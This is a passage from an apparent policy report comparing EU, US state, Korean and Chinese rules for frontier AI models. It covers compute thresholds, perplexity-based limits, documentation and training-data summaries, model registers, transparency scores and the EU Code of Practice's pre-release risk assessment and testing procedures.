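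Few companies will get near that threshold. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that modified the larger model would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. An insurer that fine-tuned the model on a million old claims of 1,000 tokens each would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. A company that reaches the threshold has lighter duties than the original developer, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and mainly has to document what it changed.

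A company often cannot know how much computation was used to train the original model. For such cases, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. For both example models, the substitute is stricter than the threshold that would apply if the developer had published its total. It is little more than a quarter of that threshold for the 400-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold falls from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a company could reach by training on about 80 billion tokens.

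The other difficulty is that some dangerous modifications, such as removing a model's safeguards, take far less than a third of the original computation, and often very little. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as leaving significance to a case-by-case assessment, which would allow the Commission to act against a company that removes them. The Commission's FAQ, however, states that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third. A company that wants legal certainty will probably rely on the one-third threshold.

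California considered a similar rule in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*. The state's current law has no separate threshold for modifications. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 test, which seems to leave out a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model.

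### Revenue and the American thresholds

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Legislation from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly uses the same threshold and counting method.

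All three states also add a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the combination is an attempt to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

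According to California Assembly's *SB 53*, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. New York's act, as the governor first signed it, had no revenue test. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it counted a company as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group of large developers.

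New York's first test was arguably better. A laboratory might raise billions of dollars, spend most of it on training and sell nothing for years. Its models could be as dangerous as Google's, but without revenue it would escape the heavier duties in all three states. Because the laws measure the previous year's revenue, they also cover fast-growing companies late. However, revenue appears in audited accounts, while a company has some freedom in how it divides computing costs among its models.

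South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Korean officials therefore have to judge a system's risk before the safety duties apply, whereas in California developers assess the risk themselves after the duties apply.

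### How well computation works as a measure

Computation is easier to check than most other measures of AI. A developer knows the amount before anybody has used the model, and usually before the model exists. Officials do not need to run tests or rely on benchmarks. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the 10^23 guideline a fairly straightforward criterion that companies can easily check.

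A fixed computation threshold can become too high for some models and too low for others. Regulators care about what a model can do, and the computation needed for a given ability falls as developers find better methods. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same abilities from half the computation. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a model with the same abilities would take 10^25 a little over three years later, and the American laws would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, other developers would keep building larger models, so the threshold would also cover more and more models with unremarkable abilities.

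Distillation makes it easier for capable models to fall below a computing threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires many of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the cost. The computation used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. The first version of New York's act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such clause. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

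Computation used after the initial training raises two problems. First, in reinforcement learning the model has to generate many attempts at each task, so the simple formula no longer gives the total. The American statutes count this computation, as does the preamble to the EU's Act, which also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Second, a stage that adds relatively little computation may make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

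Computation during use does not count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens of reasoning. A customer who has it generate more reasoning, or runs many copies on one problem, may get much better results without changing the model's legal status.

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when technical progress makes this necessary, and it can do so by delegated act, without a new law. The consolidated text of July 2026 still used 10^25. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation,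 but legislators removed that power.

### Capability, users and company size

SB 53 lists some qualities the department should look for in a definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether it covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Computation meets all of these criteria fairly well, which helps explain why it is still used despite so much criticism.

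Testing capability directly would measure the danger more closely. The EU's legal definition does this in principle, and the US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold for cyber capability. But a developer cannot know the result until it has trained the model, and by then it may already have a dangerous model on its computers. Tests also go out of date quickly. Lorica observes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while the basic measure of text prediction has held up. A developer whose own test decides its legal status also has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

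The number of users is easy to understand and gives regulators information that computation does not. A flaw like the one with two family names does more damage in a model that serves 100,000 businesses than in one that serves ten, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. But one user is enough to cause severe harm if a model helps them make a biological weapon. A count of users also doesn't measure the risk from a model that only the developer's own staff can use. The number of users therefore makes sense as an additional reason for designation, as in the EU's annex, but would be a poor main test for severe risks.

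A test of company size could use spending instead of revenue, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. This would cover well-funded laboratories without customers, which the $500 million revenue test misses. With either test, regulators would still have to work out which of a company's models need attention.

The EU's approach seems the most sensible so far. Developers must come forward if a model's training compute exceeds a threshold, and the model is then presumed to be covered. They can rebut that presumption with other evidence, and regulators can designate models below the threshold. The approach's success depends on whether the AI Office can identify dangerous models below the threshold and harmless ones above it.

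### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by another measure, perplexity, and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity, also known as the loss, is the average of −log *p* over text that the model has never seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Training uses the same error. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50 percent.

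Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations would miss. If two developers each use 10^25 FLOP and one uses them more efficiently, that developer's model should predict text better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, who makes this point and calls perplexity a better guide than computation alone, because more efficient use of computation appears to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

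Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The recent trend is based on few models. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits the set of text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

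OpenAI has proposed voluntary limits on training, not a legal test of which models are covered. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

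Davidmanheim objects that a limit on error per token would treat companies differently, because each developer has its own way of cutting text into tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter. Its error on that token is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. It has predicted the word equally well, but its average error per token is about 0.69, so a common limit would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Measuring error per character would remove this particular distortion.

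Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finding loss a much weaker basis for a limit than a research tool because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan still called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and offered to work on shared measures.

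OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on the first point. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may make the comparison less reliable. Almost all the progress between the two came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

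Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, playfully suggest that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. A developer could presumably train such a model, which would score terribly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to evade than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other ways of slowing development and would use this one only alongside them.

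A legislature that used perplexity to decide which models a law covers would also need a suitable test text. OpenAI's comes from its private code, which its competitors cannot see and which may suit its own models. A public text would not work for long, because developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. An independent body would have to assemble a text that no developer had used, keep it secret and run every candidate model on it. This would take considerably more work than using a measure calculated by multiplying three numbers.

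## What developers must record, register and publish

Once a law covers a model, the developer must document it. Regulators, downstream companies and the public each receive different parts of this documentation, and some governments also keep a register of models or services.

### Records for regulators

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the article.

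Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data, the computation used and the energy consumed. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers can keep this documentation to themselves until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

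*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for this documentation that marks who may see each item. Together, the form and the public summary divide the information as follows.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range | Nothing required |
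| Training computation | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing required |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing | One of three broad ranges for each type of data |
| Sources of training data | Categories, and how the provider obtained and selected the data | The same | Categories only | Main datasets and most-scraped websites |
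| Measures to address bias in the data | Description | Description | Nothing | Nothing required |

National authorities must request documentation through the AI Office and may request only the items they strictly need. Providers who sign the code must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so that an investigator can see what a provider knew at release.

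*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta is not among them, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so both must show in another way that they meet the documentation duties.

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or inform downstream companies. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes some sense, since a downstream company that has the weights can run any test it likes. But the weights reveal very little about the training data, so the company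 may have only the public summary to rely on for that.

Models that a developer uses only internally are a bigger gap. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in 2026 were still in internal testing, according to Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). Whether the documentation duties covered them is open to interpretation. The main disclosure duties in the American state laws also begin at deployment, according to the same commentary.

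### The public summary and the copyright policy

The training summary is the only document that every provider in the EU must publish. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it should help copyright holders, researchers, downstream companies and people whose personal data a developer may have used. The template has sections on the provider and the model, the data sources, and how the provider handles copyright and illegal content.

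Providers must give the most detail about data that was already public. They must name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), and list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains instead. Licensed data needs only a brief mention, because the copyright holder already knows about the licence. If a provider obtained a private dataset from somebody else without a commercial licence from the copyright holders, it must name the dataset only if its use is publicly known. This rule protects trade secrets, but it also allows vague descriptions in the cases where copyright holders would most like to know more.

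An author cannot use the summary to find out whether a developer trained on a particular book. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about domains not on the list, but this is voluntary.

The copyright policy is a separate document. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and Article 53 requires providers to detect and respect such reservations. Under the code's copyright chapter, signatories agree not to bypass paywalls, to obey robots.txt (a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect), to reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and to accept complaints. The chapter encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy.

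### Safety frameworks and model reports in the United States

The American state laws concentrate on severe risks and have few provisions on training data. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must update its published safety framework at least once a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework describes the company's governance, security practices, use of national and international standards, and methods for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can therefore see when a company weakens a promise, which was harder when frameworks were voluntary.

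Before releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. They can put all this in a system card, the longer document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

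A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as possible without revealing what the redaction protects. The developer must keep the full version for five years, and the Attorney General can ask for it. New York and Illinois follow California's approach closely.

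The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 leaves out the detailed disclosure of tests that California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required. A company can therefore comply by publishing a summary of its tests without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

### What a bank would learn

A developer that has signed the code must give the relevant parts of the form to downstream companies that want to build on its model, without waiting for a request. One such company might be a Spanish bank that wants to use a large American developer's model in a tool that summarises credit files.

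The bank would learn the model's name, release date, general architecture, approximate number of parameters and maximum input length. It would also learn which uses the developer intends or forbids and what software the model needs. It would learn whether the training data included web pages, private datasets, user data or synthetic data, and in general terms how the developer cleaned the data.

The bank most needs to know whether the model makes mistakes about its customers, for example by treating a second family name as a different person. Two entries on the form might help. One describes the languages, regions and fields that the training data covers, and the other describes what the developer did about bias. Both go to the authorities, not to the bank. The public summary might mention languages in general terms. The American framework and model report would not help much, since they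 deal with catastrophes such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Annex XII, which lists what downstream companies must receive, does not include test results either. But the list is a minimum, and the Act also requires the information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the bank can ask for more. A developer that has signed the code normally has to answer within 14 days, although it can withhold trade secrets. It may well answer that it has never tested for surnames, and the code's transparency chapter would not require it to run such tests.

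The documents help the bank decide whether a model is worth trying, but the bank still has to test the model on its own files, and test it again when the developer updates it.

### Registers

Developers normally register a model before anyone suspects a problem, whereas regulators have to know enough to ask for documents. The EU has only parts of such a register. The Commission's list covers models with systemic risk, and a separate database will cover most high-risk AI systems, including tools that assess people's creditworthiness. Each database entry describes the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, but has no specific field for the foundation model it runs on. Officials who found the surname fault at the bank therefore could not simply search the database for other products that use the same model.

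China's filing system goes much further, and covers services rather than models. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service, then gives the provincial cyberspace office its assessment report, a description of its training data, its instructions to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the service and pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration, which issues a filing number.

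For the assessment, the company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, according to a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. When assessors draw 1,000 of the questions at random, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Companies that use the API of a model that already has a filing can usually complete a simpler local registration.

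The Chinese authorities publish the names of approved services and the companies behind them, but not the test results. China calls the procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that needs a filing number cannot lawfully launch without one. The procedure also serves political censorship, and many of the test questions concern forbidden political content, so a filing number is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies don't need a number for models they use only internally.

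*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models without needing a licence. Before releasing a model, they would give the government information about it, including its size, training computation, data, security and test results. They would then confirm or update the entry twice a year. To limit the work, they could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. The government would keep sensitive information confidential and could fine companies a share of their turnover if they failed to register. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered.

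The proposal compares AI with industries where registers are routine. The EU requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration registers medical devices and the firms that make them. McKernon and colleagues argue that a register would tell officials which models a rule covers and who is legally responsible for them, and help them see where the technology is going. This argument is convincing for developers that a regulator would otherwise overlook, but less so for the five or ten best-known companies, which any AI regulator can already find. The proposed entries do not show which downstream companies use each model. The register would be more useful if those companies also had to record this, because officials could then trace a fault from the developer to the banks, hospitals and recruiters that use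 its model.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers at American universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies make public about their main models. For the most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies for transparency reports and collected the information themselves for six that did not provide one. They gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100, using indicators that range from data and computing power to the model's effects on society. The companies could then clarify their practices. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the transparency chapter of the EU code.

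The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation, and the use and effects of their models. Most published test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters to the bank because a model trained on the test answers will score higher than its actual ability warrants.

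The 17-point drop probably overstates the decline in openness, since the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on data, computing power and other inputs. Perhaps business customers ask for this information more often than consumers do.

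The index came out before the AI Office could enforce the rules, so the EU training summaries should be considered separately. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI, Google and Mistral at first published brief passages about their data that fell far short of the template. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though they found four elsewhere and a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

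The number of public summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 other models that seemed to need one but for which the researchers could find none. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary by late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

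The quality of the summaries has improved less. Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on 242 questions weighted by importance, giving full credit for a sufficient answer and half credit for a partial one. They give one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, which reflects how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
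|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so a newspaper could not work out which of its articles were included.

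The grades do not show whether a company has broken the law. Blankvoort and colleagues treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that go beyond the minimum. A developer that uses only licensed data can also get a high grade while revealing fairly little, because the template requires less from it. But the template does require the websites that are missing.

A separate California law on training data has had similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. The statute requires only a "high-level summary", so these disclosures may comply with it.

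### Trade secrets and empty paperwork

Developers reasonably fear that competitors will copy them. The choice and mixture of training data can make one model better than another, and a company that spends years finding a good mixture does not want to publish it. Details of security measures could also help thieves. The EU therefore gives more detail to people with a duty of confidentiality. The AI Office can see precise figures, while the public summary does not reveal the exact mixture. The risk of copying or theft is a good reason to keep some information from the public, but a poor reason to withhold it from regulators. It also does not explain why a provider would not state which version of a public archive it used.

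IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM does not compete with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable model, so it may lose less by disclosing.

The other complaint is that developers will fill in forms without disclosing much. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. The code's form partly encourages this by recommending 200 words for describing all the measures against bias in the training data, which is too few to cover every language and group of people. Even short forms take time that a small developer could spend on testing.

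Written statements give regulators something to check. An official can compare a list of domains with a crawler's logs, and a false claim about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty under SB 53. Vague statements are harder to disprove, so regulators also have to reject documents with too little detail. The AI Office can demand corrections to a training summary and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larger companies can't easily argue that nobody can complete the template, because Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got good grades. However, both train on open data and have less reason to hide its source.

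## Risk assessment and testing before release

Much of what regulators read about a model describes tests its developer has already run. The American state laws leave the choice of tests almost entirely to developers. The EU sets out a detailed procedure in the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice. CSET called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

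The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Much of what it requires was already industry practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

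### Identifying the risk

A developer training a model that will exceed 10^25 FLOP first needs a written safety framework if it wants to sell access to the model in Europe. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. During training, staff run quick, often automated tests at points the framework sets in advance, such as each time the computation used has doubled.

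The developer must complete a full assessment before release. The developer first lists the large-scale risks the model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The list must include four risks, whatever the model's intended use: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. For example, a developer that built its model for programmers must still include biological weapons.

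Discrimination is among the examples of risks that developers must consider, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could also mistake a second family name for a different person, so the chapter probably doesn't require the developer to test for that fault.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. For example, a student with no laboratory experience might try to produce a known virus, which calls for a test of whether the model can teach basic skills. If the scenario instead involves a trained microbiologist stuck on a difficult step, the developer needs to test whether the model can solve problems that experts cannot. The chapter lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

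### Testing the model

The developer does part of the analysis without the model, by reading the scientific literature, interviewing experts, reviewing past incidents and checking what competing models can already do. If the experts say that most novices fail for lack of practical skill, testing the model on textbook biology will reveal little about the risk.

The model evaluations range from sets of questions with known answers to red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. In a human uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. For classified or dangerous subjects, testers can use a harmless stand-in. The chapter also requires some open-ended testing, since a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought of.

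A finished model normally refuses to help with biological weapons, so testing only that version would mostly measure its refusals. Testers therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also bring out the model's full abilities, a process the chapter calls elicitation, for example by giving it software tools, letting it reason for longer or training it further on relevant examples. Their efforts must at least match those of the people who might misuse the model. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

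The safeguards need separate tests, which have statistical limits. If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, because the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3/*n* when none of *n* attempts succeeds. At that rate, a thousand similar attempts by the public would produce about ten successes.

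The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express these estimates as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood against severity, or numerical ranges. Numbers are easier to challenge later, but with so little experience of AI-assisted biological attacks, they may look more exact than they are.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

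To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer compares the results with tiers it has defined in its framework. Each tier is a measurable level of ability, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biology, a developer might set the first tier at explaining published research clearly. A second might begin when novices using the model complete a harmless laboratory exercise twice as often as novices using only the internet. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier requires.

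The developer must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the testers may not have brought out everything it can do, and users may find a way around the safeguards. If a tier starts at a factor of two, the developer should therefore add that tier's safeguards before its tests show a factor of two.

The company may release the model only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, limit it to vetted users or strengthen the safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The same rule applies to continued development and to use inside the company, although a model can normally do a lot in a laboratory before anyone finishes a full assessment.

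Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its filters and refusals. The chapter therefore requires developers to secure the weights against attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Developers must also protect against any other attackers they expect, which for the most capable models presumably includes foreign intelligence services. A model needs no such protection if anyone can already download a more capable one.

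The developer writes the tiers and judges whether the model has reached them, so a lenient company could set the boundaries high, although it must justify them to the AI Office. The chapter also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, whereas a Californian developer mainly has to follow its own published plan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) uses xAI to show how little such a plan can contain, since the company's framework complies with California's law but describes its practices only briefly and in general terms.

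### Forecasting the next tier

The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers may use joint forecasts, but each developer must state its assumptions.

Suppose a developer estimates in December that its models have a 20 percent chance of reaching the second biological tier by March and a 60 percent chance by September. If the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build, the developer should start building them immediately. Without a forecast, it might not learn that it needs them until a few weeks before the planned release, when delay is most expensive.

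Officials can compare the forecasts with what happens later, but a company will pass so few tiers that it could take years to tell poor judgment from bad luck. A developer also has some reason to forecast a late date, because an early one obliges it to spend money on safeguards.

### The model report

The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks. In the biological example, the report would include all relevant test results, describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It would also give the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, such as customers connecting the model to automated laboratory equipment.

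For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection prevents the company from showing only flattering examples. Five is a small sample, but the AI Office may request more.

The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, and the company has already sent its main justification, the full version can come up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore receive the full report after people have started using the model. Reports on later changes to the model are part of post-release monitoring.

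### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code divides this work within the company into four responsibilities. The chapter describes a way to assign them, and companies that adopt it, where appropriate to the risks, are presumed to have met the requirement.

| Responsibility | Who normally holds it | Task in the biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk committee | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risk |
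| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risk and the response to any serious incident |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Helps with the assessment and checks how the research and product executives manage the risk |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate | Gives the board evidence of whether the procedure works |

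The head of research usually wants to release the model, and may have promised investors a date. The separate risk officer is meant to raise objections that the research team has reasons to overlook, but the chapter does not give this officer a veto. The model report has to describe how the company reached its decision, so the AI Office might learn of a serious disagreement if the company describes it honestly.

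Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because thorough tests need the same chips that researchers want for the next model. A further measure concerns "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of it include anonymous surveys in which employees say they feel comfortable raising concerns. A regulator can more easily check whether the company ran such a survey than whether employees trusted it enough to answer frankly.

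In October 2026, the European Commission published a detailed interpretation, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for dividing the four responsibilities. The Commission found this division to be the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification.

### Outside evaluators

The Code requires both the developer and independent outside evaluators to test the model. The evaluators must be given adequate access, information and time. They must know the subject, have experience of testing models and keep sensitive results secure. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers without their permission, because it could otherwise train its next model on the test questions.

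The Code has two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if it shows, using benchmarks and a comparison of the risks, that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The earlier model can also be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the full procedure.

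A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it failed to appoint any after an early search for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is understandable because few organisations know both virology and language models, but it weakens the requirement most in the most specialised subjects. A developer that does use outside evaluators has to explain its choice to the AI Office and attach any available reports, while the evaluators keep control over publication.

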